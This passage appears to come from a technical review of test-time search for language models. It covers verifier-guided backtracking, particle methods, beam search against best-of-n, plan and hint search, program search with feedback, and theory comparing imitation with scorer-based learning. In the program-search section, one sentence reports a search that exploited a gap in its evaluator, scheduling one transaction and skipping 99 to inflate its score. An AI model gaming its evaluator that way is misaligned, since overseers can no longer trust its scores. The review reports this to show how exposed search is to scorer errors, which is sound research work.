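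The main theorem assumes that every estimated value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that finished answers get exact scores. For answers of *H* steps, VGB then needs a number of turns proportional to *H*² × (1 + ε)⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished answer, so the program may have to repeat it on the order of *H* times. The total number of turns therefore grows with *H*³, or with *H*² in an improved version. With large sets of possible steps, the total also grows with the step-level coefficient, but it never depends on the sequence-level coefficient.

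The bounded-factor assumption is strong because it rules out any verifier that gives a value of zero to a text that could still succeed. A second theorem needs neither this assumption nor exact final scores, but it guarantees less. It requires only that the ratios between estimated and true values, in both directions, average at most 1 + ε over the target policy's partial answers. Then, for any small δ, all but a share δ of the target policy's answers are at most 48*H*(1 + ε)²/δ times as probable under the target policy as under VGB. This bounds the coverage profile of VGB's own output, so a user can apply best-of-*n* to VGB's samples. With *H* = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 38,400. That is only about 27 times smaller than the 2²⁰ in the opening example, but the bound grows in proportion to length, while 2ᴴ doubles with every step.

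Ordinary training does not ensure even this weaker condition. Developers typically train a verifier on the base model's own samples, which rarely include the texts that lead to success on a hard problem. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a verifier whose average error on the base model's samples is exponentially small. But it gives no useful guidance on the texts that the target policy writes, so no algorithm can sample well with it.

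The tests of VGB mostly measure how closely its output matches the intended distribution. In one, Qwen-2.5-0.5B had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". VGB wrote more coherent sentences than the standard method, which blocks forbidden tokens one at a time. In another, the same model generated test cases for a Python function. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, but two other measures hardly changed. VGB also took less time than step-by-step sampling on a synthetic task designed to produce late feedback, but in most tests its benefits required more computation. None of the tests involved mathematical reasoning.

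Botta and colleagues tested a simpler form of backtracking. When the verifier rejects the text, the program erases the last four tokens and rewrites them greedily, at most four times per answer. On 10,000 bracket-matching prompts unlike the training data, this reduced errors from 240 to 179. When CodeLlama wrote test cases, the share that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. A verifier that gave random scores reached 66.3%, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the gain. But the 66.0% figure has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance.

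*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a wider class of random processes that can return to earlier states. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends VGB to continuous outputs such as images. It reports gains at larger budgets, but at small budgets the overhead of running the verifier can cancel the gains.

### Particle methods

VGB takes its steps one after another, which makes it slow. Particle methods, also called Sequential Monte Carlo, work on many partial answers in parallel. The program extends each of *N* partial answers by one step and weights it by its new estimated value divided by the old one. It then draws *N* partial answers from this set in proportion to the weights, so it copies promising ones and tends to drop poor ones.

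In the example with 20 binary choices, eight partial answers and a perfect verifier give a 92% chance of success. The method fails only if all eight make the wrong choice at the same position. Best-of-8 also generates 160 choices but succeeds only 0.0008% of the time.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most

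√(*H*² × *C* × (*D* + 1)/*N*),

where *C* is the step-level coefficient and *D* is a limit on the χ² divergence caused by errors in the values. The same two properties, step-level coverage and accurate values, therefore matter for particle methods too. The bound is cautious. With perfect values in the 20-choice example, it says nothing until *N* exceeds 800. The method needs about *H* rounds, which the program can run in parallel across the partial answers, while VGB needs at least on the order of *H*² turns in sequence.

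Particle methods have a limit that backtracking might avoid. Golowich and colleagues prove that the number of partial answers needed by any particle method that never uses later scores to revise an earlier selection grows with the length of the answer, even if all estimated values are within a constant factor of the truth. The minimum they prove grows more slowly than the logarithm of the length.

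### Comparisons with best-of-n

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that guided search helped most on problems of moderate difficulty. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reported a similar pattern when a search returned a single answer, but the pattern reversed when the search returned many.

They compared beam search with independent sampling by the share of problems for which at least one finished answer was correct. The table shows how many percentage points beam search gained or lost on the MATH benchmark with DeepSeekMath 7B and a verifier trained to estimate values.

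| Difficulty level | One finished answer | 32 finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |

The comparison gives both methods the same number of finished answers, but beam search used more computation. It generated eight candidates per step for each partial answer it kept, so it wrote roughly eight times as much text as independent sampling. At equal computation, its losses would be larger. Its gains with one finished answer are also less impressive than they look, since independent sampling could have drawn about eight answers with the same computation, though it would then have needed a scorer to choose among them.

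To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial answer several times and counted it as valid if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model had produced valid partial answers at some step, but the verifier had discarded them all. In the rest, the model had produced no valid partial answer at some step. Selecting partial answers at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, increased how often a valid one was kept by up to 12 percentage points.

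Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a process verifier of the same size on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Their paper, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, reports how many tokens each method generated.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Best of six candidates at each step | 71.6% | 56 million |
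| Beam search, four partial answers | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from best-of-8 in accuracy, but beam search generated about 2.6 times as many tokens and tree search about 11 times as many. Best-of-*n* could have drawn about 20 answers with beam search's token count, or about 87 with tree search's. Choosing the best of six candidates at each step used a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and was about one percentage point less accurate.

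Greedy best-first search did much worse. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes this method as always extending the highest-scoring unfinished answer anywhere in the tree. The search reached a final answer only about half the time.

One unusually low score pulls down the average for Monte Carlo tree search. The method scored 31.7% on the science and mathematics questions from MMLU, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, tree search would average 73.0% and best-of-8 would average 72.6%. Tree search also did better on the small AIME 2025 set, scoring 23.3% against 13.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. It may therefore have a small advantage on some problems, but this experiment doesn't justify using 11 times as much compute.

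The verifier's scores were less reliable early in an answer. Their correlation with whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps before the end. Best-of-8 uses only the finished answer's score, while beam search also depends on the early scores. Cinquin and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search performed relatively well because their version used only the scores of finished answers.

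Particle methods have had better results. Golowich and colleagues compared one that used 32 partial answers with best-of-32 on MATH500 and two years of AIME problems. They ran each method 100 times on each MATH500 problem. The particle method was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. Both methods generated similar amounts of text, but the particle method also called the verifier after every step, which adds computation unless the verifier can reuse its earlier calculations.

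More accurate values did not make the particle method more accurate on these problems. When Golowich and colleagues sharpened the verifier's scores, the estimated divergence from the target often grew, and accuracy often rose with it. They suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial answers but also some correct ones. That loss matters for reproducing the full range of correct answers, but a user who needs only one can tolerate it.

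Fadeeva and colleagues combine random step selection with voting. For each step, their program draws up to five candidates and accepts each with a probability that depends on its estimated correctness and value. If it rejects all five, it picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. It writes several answers this way and returns the most common result. On average over five benchmarks, the method was more accurate than ordinary voting, verifier-weighted voting, beam search and a particle method. The paper measures computation by the number of tokens the generator writes. But in the main experiments, two 7-billion-parameter verifiers scored the steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, so the method could compare less favorably on total computation.

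### What decides the outcome

Whether guiding each step beats ranking whole answers depends partly on how many samples whole-answer sampling needs. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.9, so a complete answer is correct 35% of the time. Suppose also that the verifier in a guided search leads it to a correct answer on 90% of such problems but always discards the correct path on the other 10%. Guided search then solves 90% of the problems however long it runs. Independent sampling with an exact final check solves 35% with one sample and 88% with five, then overtakes guided search at six samples with 92%. This would produce the same kind of reversal that Yu and colleagues observed.

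If each of the ten steps instead had probability 0.1, a complete answer would be correct once in ten billion draws. Independent sampling would be impractical, and even a guided search that failed on half the problems would do far better. Guided search therefore helps most when success requires many moderately unlikely steps. It helps little when complete answers are often right already, or when nearly all the difficulty lies in a single step.

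These long chains of unlikely steps are also the hardest for the verifier. It has to recognize progress early, when its scores are least reliable, and on problems where few candidates are worth keeping. Yu and colleagues found that verifiers discarded all valid partial answers most often when such answers were rare. Beam search's losses at 32 finished answers were also larger on difficulty levels left out of training. For the hardest level, the loss was 32.8 percentage points when it was left out and 23.9 when it was included.

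How the program uses the scores may matter as much as how accurate they are. The studies by Golowich, Cinquin, and Fadeeva and their colleagues all used the same process verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The two studies that found guidance better selected steps at random in proportion to their scores, while the beam searches that failed to beat best-of-8 always kept the top-scoring candidates. Random selection gives an underrated step some chance of being kept. But the two favorable studies also used smaller generators, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, whose mistakes a 7-billion-parameter verifier may catch more easily. An experiment that varied the selection rule and the generator separately, and counted the verifier's computation, could show which difference matters more.

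## Can search find answers the model almost never gives to the original prompt?

Best-of-*n* and step-by-step guidance both choose among continuations of one fixed prompt, so they depend on the probabilities the model assigns to those continuations. The same model may give the correct answer a much higher probability after a different prompt. Adding a plan, an earlier attempt or a test result to the prompt can therefore let a search find answers that the model almost never gives to the original prompt.

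Suppose a model's direct answer to a problem is right with probability 0.00001. When prompted separately for a plan, the model writes a useful one 2% of the time, and with a useful plan in the prompt, its answer is right 5% of the time. Generating a new plan and then one answer therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, which is 100 times the probability for a direct answer. The actual probability may be higher because other plans could sometimes lead to a correct answer.

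The improvement comes from asking for the plan separately. A direct answer that starts with a useful plan would presumably also finish correctly about 5% of the time, so at most 0.00001/0.05, or 0.02%, of direct answers can start with one. When asked only for a plan, the model writes a useful one 2% of the time.

Plans also take computation. If a plan costs as much to write as an answer, a budget worth 1,000 answers could be spent in any of these ways:

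| Plans | Answers per plan | Chance of at least one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 direct answers | 1% |
| 500 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 9 | 52% |
| 10 | 99 | 18% |

Writing a new plan for every answer uses half the budget, while a set of ten plans includes a useful one only 18% of the time.

### The model's own text and outside information

The plan in this example contains only what the model can work out from the problem and its training. A test result also depends on a checker outside the model, so it can supply facts the model cannot work out.

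For example, suppose the answer is a secret string of 20 binary digits. If the checker reports only whether a guess is right, 1,000 different guesses have about a 0.1% chance of including the answer, whatever plans the model writes first. If the checker reports how many digits are correct, the model can find the answer in at most 21 tests by changing one digit at a time and keeping each change that raises the count.

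Showing the model all of its earlier attempts adds only its own text to the prompt, but selecting just the attempts that scored best also adds information from the scorer.

### Searching over plans

PlanSearch, a 2024 method described in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2025), relies entirely on the model's own text until the final check. The program prompts the model for a few observations about a programming problem, usually three to six, and then for further observations based on every combination of up to two of them. After combining the new observations in the same way, it prompts for a solution in words, which the model turns into pseudocode and then into Python. For each solution in words, the program also sends a prompt that calls the solution wrong and requests another. It doesn't check the solution first, so the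 criticism adds no outside information.

The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Model | One direct attempt | 200 direct attempts | 200 PlanSearch attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

The paper's abstract compares Claude's 77.0% with 60.6% for repeated sampling, but the 60.6% is GPT-4o's result. With Claude in both conditions, the gain is 21.4 percentage points. Each PlanSearch attempt also generates more text than a direct attempt. When Wang and colleagues compared the methods at equal computation, PlanSearch still did better once the compute budget was large enough.

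Another experiment suggests why the plans matter. GPT-4o-mini wrote five plans for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs for each plan. With the plan fixed, success rates moved toward 0% or 100%, so a bad plan usually failed no matter how many programs the model wrote from it. More varied plans make it more likely that at least one is right, but they can lower the accuracy of a single attempt, as they did for Claude.

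PlanSearch added only half a percentage point for o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The model already solved 90.8% of the problems with 200 direct attempts, so there was little left to gain. A model of this kind may also try several plans within one answer, even without PlanSearch.

### When hints help and when they hurt

The evidence for GuidedSampling, a similar method for mathematics, is weaker. Labiad and colleagues tested it on MATH500 with 25 pairings of Qwen2.5 models, one to suggest ideas and one to answer. When they let ordinary sampling use less restrictive settings, GuidedSampling changed pass@50 by −2.2 to +0.1 percentage points compared with ordinary sampling. It produced only one or two ideas per problem on average.

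Hints can hurt because they divide the budget. If each of *M* hints gets an equal share of the draws, and *p*ⱼ is the success probability with hint *j*, then hints raise the chance of at least one success exactly when

average of −ln(1 − *p*ⱼ) > −ln(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the success probability without a hint. For small probabilities, −ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to *p*, so hints help if they raise the average success probability.

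Suppose one of ten hints gives a success probability of 5% and the other nine give 0.1%. Ten draws per hint, or 100 in total, then produce at least one success 45% of the time. Without hints, 100 draws would do so 39% of the time if *p* is 0.5% and 63% of the time if *p* is 1%. The hints therefore help on the harder problem but hurt on the easier one.

Labiad and colleagues changed the method by asking for up to ten specific hints in a single list. On MATH problems that a model had failed in all 100 attempts, the new version usually raised pass@50, by up to 9.7 percentage points.

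### Training a model to write better hints

In the same September 2026 paper, Labiad and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write hints for a 32-billion-parameter one, which they left unchanged. They used 10,776 DeepMath problems that the larger model had solved in less than 5% of 128 attempts. For each problem, the small model wrote eight lists of hints, and the larger model wrote 128 answers per list, divided among the hints in that list. In the more successful version, a list's reward was the share of answers that were correct when the larger model used the list's best hint. Reinforcement learning then made the small model more likely to write lists with above-average rewards.

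The researchers tested the result on problems that the larger model had failed in all 128 attempts. The table shows the percentage of these problems that each method solved with 128 new answers per problem from that model. Repeated sampling still solves some of them, as the earlier resampling showed.

| Source of hints | DeepMath | Omni-MATH 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeated sampling) | 19.0 | 11.3 |
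| Ten fixed, general hints | 22.6 | 11.2 |
| Untrained 7-billion-parameter model | 28.9 | 15.0 |
| Untrained 32-billion-parameter model | 33.8 | 15.3 |
| Trained 7-billion-parameter model | 39.2 | 18.6 |

Writing a list with the small model takes about a quarter of the computation of one answer, so the method and repeated sampling are compared at nearly the same computation. Training takes much more, because scoring the eight lists for one problem requires 1,024 answers.

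The row for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model gives the most direct evidence about the fixed-prompt limit. That model wrote both the hints and the answers, with no test results and no further training, yet it solved 33.8% of the DeepMath problems instead of 19.0%.

The gains depend mostly on hints that fit the problem. When Labiad and colleagues paired each problem with hints the trained model had written for a different problem, the larger model solved 23.9%, about the same as with general hints. A language-model judge found the final answer in only 0.44% of the trained model's hints. Spreading the 128 answers over ten hints instead of one raised the share of problems solved from 22.7% to 39.8%, while the accuracy of a single answer hardly changed. The hints also helped Llama-3.3-70B, which was not used in training. It solved 34.3% of the DeepMath problems with them, 28.9% with its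 own hints and 26.2% with none.

The researchers also trained the small model to answer problems directly. With 128 attempts, it solved 24.7% of the DeepMath problems, while the larger model with trained hints solved 39.2%. But with a single attempt, the small model was right 16.3% of the time and the larger model with hints only 2.2%. Trained hints were therefore the better choice only for someone who could draw many answers and recognize a correct one.

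The larger model typically wrote only about 800 tokens per answer. Hints might add less to models that reason at length, just as PlanSearch added less to o1-mini.

### Pushing samples apart

Some methods keep the prompt but let each answer depend on the others. For example, Helcig and Jaggi's sampler for diffusion language models discourages repetition. This changes the distribution of each answer, so the limit of *kp* on coordinated samples does not apply.

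Raising the temperature also makes answers more varied, but it lowers accuracy more. Helcig and Jaggi compared this with their sampler on GSM8K, using ten answers per problem, when the model treated the whole response as one block. At the best temperature, at least one answer was correct on 81.3% of problems, and 41.3% of individual answers were correct. With their sampler, these figures were 86.8% and 56.2%. Variety alone is not enough, because at an even higher temperature answers differed more but the share of problems with a correct answer fell to 62.8%.

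The benefits depend on the task. On MATH, with blocks of 32 tokens, the sampler raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 56.8% to 59.9%, but majority-vote accuracy stayed at about 40%. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, it lowered the accuracy of individual answers from 54.4% to 48.1%. These tests drew only ten answers per problem, so they provide little evidence about answers that a model gives once in thousands of draws.

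### Program search with feedback

Program search uses an evaluator throughout the search, not just at the end. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's system of this kind. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, shows a language model some of the better ones, and prompts it to write modified versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new programs, and the cycle repeats.

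Program search can return answers that the model would almost never write itself. In a circle-packing problem, for example, the model can write a short program that runs a numerical optimizer to find the circles' positions. The model needs to give reasonable probability only to the program, not to the coordinates it outputs. Repeatedly sampling programs without feedback has the same advantage, so a discovery by program search is evidence for the value of the feedback loop only if such sampling does worse.

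In several comparisons, independent sampling did not do much worse than guided search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source successor to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A simple sequential method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, matched or beat it on six. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts may be partly due to luck.

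How people set up the problem mattered more. On one of the nine problems, an inequality, all three methods had reached a bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. A better mathematical formulation, supplied by the researchers rather than the search, let all three reach 0.3482.

Other comparisons favor feedback. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared its full search with repeated requests using only the original prompt and starting program. Over three runs, the full search did better on average on every benchmark in the comparison. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for managing mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run. Searches that modified earlier programs kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals. Gideoni and colleagues mostly used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may explain some of the difference,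 since a stronger model can reach good programs without feedback.

Search with feedback also has to divide its budget between longer runs and more independent restarts. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 steps each. On one scheduling task, with a tenth of the full budget, the best plan was 4 runs of 196 steps for one strategy and 36 runs of 22 steps for another. On a different task, a strategy got more than four times any earlier score by exploiting a gap in the evaluator with a program that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. Search with feedback is therefore as exposed to scorer errors as best-of-*n*.

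### When the feedback contains the missing facts

*Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) offers a clearer test of outside information. GPT-4.1-mini revised a task's instructions up to seven times, and the researchers tested the best version on new examples. Some tasks depended on facts missing from the original instructions, such as the names of a company's support queues. The feedback was the score and up to four failed examples with their expected answers or grading criteria.

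| Task | No feedback | Feedback, restarting from the original | Feedback, revising the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests to named queues | 0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Replying under company policies | 5.6% | 29.4% | 98.1% |
| Converting dates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drawing conclusions from negated sentences | 89.7% | 89.9% | 91.0% |

Feedback made a large difference on the first two tasks, where the model otherwise had no information about the queue names or policies. It made little or no difference on the last two, where the model could already do well. Restarting did worse than revising the best version, partly because every revision was based on the same four failures. When each revision was instead based on a summary of all the failures, restarting reached 62.5% and 79.4% on the first two tasks, still well below revising the best version from four failures at a time. Revising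 the best version preserved what earlier feedback had revealed and exposed new failures.

The search also has to record facts from the feedback in the instructions. On a task with 12 banking categories that the instructions did not name, revising the best version of the instructions reached only 37.2%. Adding one sentence that told the model to copy facts from the feedback into the instructions raised this to 85.6%.

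Feedback can also narrow the search too much. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote a program to read durations and each attempt restarted from the original, feedback with four failed examples lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 56.2%. The model focused on the formats in the examples and often dropped others it had handled without feedback.

### Did the model already have the ability?

It is fair to say that PlanSearch and hints that a model writes for itself only expose ability the model already had, since no new information about the problem enters before the final check. But the fixed-prompt limit still applies to anyone with a limited budget, and changing the prompt still overcomes it.

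The objection fails for the queue names, because they came from the feedback. Trained hints are a mixed case. The search added no information about the test problems, but the small model that wrote the hints had learned from the answers to thousands of other problems. It may have learned how to bring out the larger model's ability, or it may solve part of the problem itself and include the key step in the hint.

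An experiment could separate exposed ability from outside information by giving the same model four kinds of prompt, with the same total computation and the same final checker:

- the original problem only
- the problem with the model's own plans and earlier attempts, but no test results
- the same material with test results from an unrelated problem
- the same material with the real test results.

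If the model's own plans and attempts work as well as real results, the model already had the ability but the original prompt didn't elicit it. If only real results help, the solution depends on outside information. The unrelated results would show whether a longer or more varied prompt is enough. Labiad and colleagues ran a similar check by swapping hints between problems, and Yang and Shi compared searches with and without feedback, but neither study combined all four conditions.

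A second measurement could show how rare the answers were to begin with. Researchers could draw answers using a fixed set of randomly chosen hints and give each correct one the weight

(its probability after the original prompt) / (its average probability over the hints).

Wrong answers get a weight of 0. The average weight estimates the original success probability, even when that probability is far too small to measure by direct sampling. The weights can vary enormously for long answers, so the method would work best on short ones. It could show whether a search saves a few hundred draws or finds answers that direct sampling would never reach in practice.

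## When does learning from a scorer beat imitating correct answers?

Developers can also use correct answers or scores to train the base model itself. Setlur and colleagues introduced anti-concentration, the condition that a model's samples beat its own average reward by a set margin often enough, to compare two kinds of training:

- In imitation, an expert writes *n* correct answers and the model learns to write similar ones. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions is an example.
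- In scorer-based learning, the base model writes *n* answers, an annotator labels each with its reward, and the labels guide the choice of a better policy. Reinforcement learning is an example, and Setlur and colleagues also include best-of-*n* with a trained verifier.

Some researchers call imitation "verifier-free", but collecting the answers to imitate may still require a checker. For example, one common method samples answers from the base model and keeps only the correct ones. The model is then trained on those answers without scores that would show which are better.

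Some correct answers are better than others because the theory uses the token-budget reward, which is higher the sooner the solution appears. Whether a model learns from a scorer or imitates correct answers, the target is the best policy within a χ² distance κ of the base model. Setlur and colleagues limit the distance because a model trained on answers very unlike its own may just memorize them. The shortfall is the target policy's mean reward minus the trained model's.

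### Why imitation needs many examples

Suppose the budget is 100 tokens, and an expert solves a prompt by method X or method Y. The learner has 100 of the expert's answers but doesn't know which of two situations it is in:

- X earns 90 and Y earns 60, and the expert uses X 55% of the time.
- X earns 10 and Y earns 40, and the expert uses X 50% of the time.

The expert uses X about 55 times in one situation and about 50 in the other. Chance alone typically shifts the count by about 5, so the learner can't reliably tell the situations apart.

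| How often the learner uses X | Shortfall if X is better | Shortfall if Y is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 55% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 100% | −13.5 | 15 |

The two shortfalls always add up to 1.5, because the rewards in one situation are the reverse of those in the other, so any learner falls short by at least 0.75 in one of them. The 1.5 is the standard deviation of the rewards, 15, divided by the square root of the number of answers, 100. With 10,000 answers, the learner could detect a shift of five percentage points but not one of half a point, and the total would fall to 0.15.

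Setlur and colleagues set up this choice separately for *k* groups of prompts. Each group gets only about *n*/*k* of the expert's answers, so the shortfall is at least of order

σ × √(*k*/*n*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the expert's rewards on the median prompt. If the rewards hardly vary on more than half of the prompts, the bound is small, however much they vary on the rest. The theorem extends an earlier one by Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, which Setlur and colleagues describe as limited to a single prompt unless the mix of prompts can also change.

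This is a worst-case result. For any expert, there are similar experts and rewards on which imitation does this badly, but an actual task may be much easier. The reversed rewards are also somewhat artificial. In practice, a developer can often see where the solution appears in an answer and train only on the answers that reach it soonest. The proof assumes the learner returns one of the candidate experts, but the cancellation in the example suggests this assumption isn't essential.

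### What labeled samples provide

The scorer-based method in the theorem starts with a set of candidate reward functions and keeps those that fit the labels. It scores each policy by its lowest mean reward under any remaining candidate, then chooses the policy with the highest score, so a policy isn't chosen just because one candidate overestimates its reward.

If the labels are exact, a candidate that is wrong on a share *q* of the base model's samples fits all *n* labels with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is less than *e*⁻ⁿ𐞥. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 labels, we can be 95% confident that every candidate that fits all the labels is wrong on at most ln(1,000/0.05)/10,000, or about 0.1%, of samples. Each mistake is off by at most the budget *H*, so the average error on the base model's samples is at most 0.001 × *H*.

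The error could be larger on a better policy's answers, and anti-concentration limits how much larger. The proof uses the policy that keeps only the base model's answers above the anti-concentration threshold. As explained earlier, it does at least as well as the target policy and makes each answer at most 1/c times as probable. Its average error is therefore at most 1/c times as large, and the shortfall is at most of order

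*H* × ln(number of candidates/δ)/(c × *n*),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. In the example, this is 0.4% of *H* if c is 0.25 and 10% if c is 0.01. For noisy labels, Setlur and colleagues add the variance of the noise to *H*.

The bound is on the number of labels the method needs. The method also has to search over all policies for the best one, and the theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to do that. Reinforcement learning is a practical way to approximate this search.

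### How the gap depends on data and coverage

Setlur and colleagues call heterogeneity high when the standard deviation σ is proportional to the token budget. In that case, ignoring constants and logarithms, imitation falls short by 1/√*n* of the maximum reward, and scorer-based learning falls short by at most 1/(c × *n*) of it.

| Examples *n* | Imitation | Scorer, c = 0.25 | Scorer, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
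| 100 | 10% | 4% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.0004% | 0.01% |

Learning from a scorer beats imitating correct answers once the number of examples, *n*, exceeds roughly 1/c², where c is the coverage. That threshold is 16 examples at c = 0.25 but a trillion at c = 0.000001, so the result depends on good coverage.

Setlur and colleagues state their main theorem for *n* growing in proportion to *H*. Imitation's shortfall is then of order *H*/√*H* = √*H*, while the scorer's stays constant, so the gap grows as √*H*. This gap is in tokens of reward. As a share of the maximum reward, the guaranteed gap shrinks as 1/√*H*, and is about 1% with a budget of 10,000 tokens and 10,000 examples. The theorem therefore does not imply that the difference in accuracy will keep growing.

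Imitation's bound depends on how much the expert's rewards vary, but the main theorem assumes variation in the base model's rewards, and the lemma connecting the two is weak. It limits the difference between the two variances to *H* × σ × √(κ/2), where σ is now the base model's standard deviation. At κ = 0.5, the value Setlur and colleagues used to measure anti-concentration on MATH, this limit is *H* × σ/2. A reward between 0 and *H* can't have a standard deviation above *H*/2, so the limit is never smaller than σ², and the lemma allows an expert whose rewards don't vary at all.

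For example, suppose a base model reaches the solution at token 21 in 70% of samples and never reaches it in the other 30%. The base model's rewards vary widely, but an expert policy that always succeeds is only 0.43 away from it and always earns the same reward. Imitating that expert would not involve the uncertainty in the proof.

Wachi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring variation only among correct answers. They find that correct answers vary most when the token budget is close to the average number of tokens the model needs, which makes the worst case for imitation hardest there. At such budgets, some correct answers are short by luck and others barely fit. Learning from a scorer is also most efficient in this range.

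Their experiments support the reinforcement learning half of this comparison. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that draws several answers per prompt and makes those with above-average scores more probable. Accuracy was negligible when the budget was far below the average solution length, rose sharply as the budget approached that length, and leveled off once the budget reached about 1.5 times that length. The main experiments did not include imitation, so the prediction that it would struggle at the same budgets remains theoretical.

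### What changes if only correctness matters

If every correct answer earns the same reward, an expert that gives only correct answers has no variation in reward, and the argument for imitation's slow progress no longer applies. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove that imitation then improves much faster. They assume that the expert is one of a known set of policies, and that training picks the policy in this set that gives the examples the highest probability. With confidence 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

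6 × ln(2 × number of policies/δ)/*n*

if the expert is always optimal, and at most the square root of this otherwise. With 1,000 policies, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limits are 0.6% and 8%. The slow rate appears only to the extent that the expert itself falls short of the best possible reward.

For plain accuracy, the error from imitating correct answers can shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, as it does with scorer-based learning, but without the factor of 1/c. The √*H* result depends on a reward that makes slow correct answers worse than fast ones. Wachi and colleagues leave extending their theory to ordinary right-or-wrong rewards as an open problem.

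The faster rate requires the set of possible experts to be small. This is a strong assumption, since two experts may agree on which answers are correct but word them differently. Joshi and colleagues show how ordinary imitation can fail without it. Suppose the only correct answer to every prompt is 0, but the learner also considers a rule that accepts both 0 and 1. Every example is a 0, which fits both rules. A learner that considers every policy allowed by either rule can fit the examples perfectly and still answer 1 on new prompts.

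They also give a method that succeeds without seeing any rewards. It assigns a weight to each candidate rule and gives the answer accepted by rules with the most total weight. After seeing the expert's answer, it drops the rules that reject that answer and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the method's answer. The total weight never rises, while each mistake doubles the true rule's weight, so with 1,000 rules of equal initial weight, the method can make at most nine mistakes. Finding the answer with the most weight would be impractical for long texts, but the result shows that imitation fails in this example because of the training method, not because it lacks a scorer.

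*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) offers a related but different explanation for the success of reinforcement learning. Training a reward model on a dataset and then using it for reinforcement learning often works better than training on the data directly, even though doing so can't add information to the dataset. Of the explanations they tested, Swamy and colleagues found the most support for the idea that a rule for recognizing good answers may be much easier to learn than a policy for writing them, so reinforcement learning needs to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple rule. The explanation by Setlur and colleagues doesn't assume that judging is easier than writing, but it needs correct answers of varying quality. The one by Swamy and colleagues could also apply when all correct answers are equally good.

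### A task with a hidden sequence

Setlur and colleagues first tested their theory on an artificial task. The prompt has five numbers from 1 to 10, and the model has to double each, add 5, and write the results in a row somewhere in its response. For 1, 2, 5, 3, 8, the correct sequence is 7, 9, 15, 11, 21. They fine-tuned GPT2-xl, an older language model, on examples from programs of varying skill. The best programs wrote the sequence immediately, while weaker ones made several attempts.

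For imitation, they trained this base model on its own correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they trained another copy of GPT2-xl to predict the reward, then trained the base model to earn high predicted rewards. Finding the token where the solution first appears takes several calls to the checker, so they used fewer prompts to keep the total at *n* calls.

With 1,024 examples, imitation fell further behind the expert as the token budget grew. Reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert until the budget became so large that the reward predictions got worse. With a fixed budget of 64 tokens, extra data helped reinforcement learning more than imitation. These trends match the theory, but the researchers designed the base model to have the properties the theory requires.

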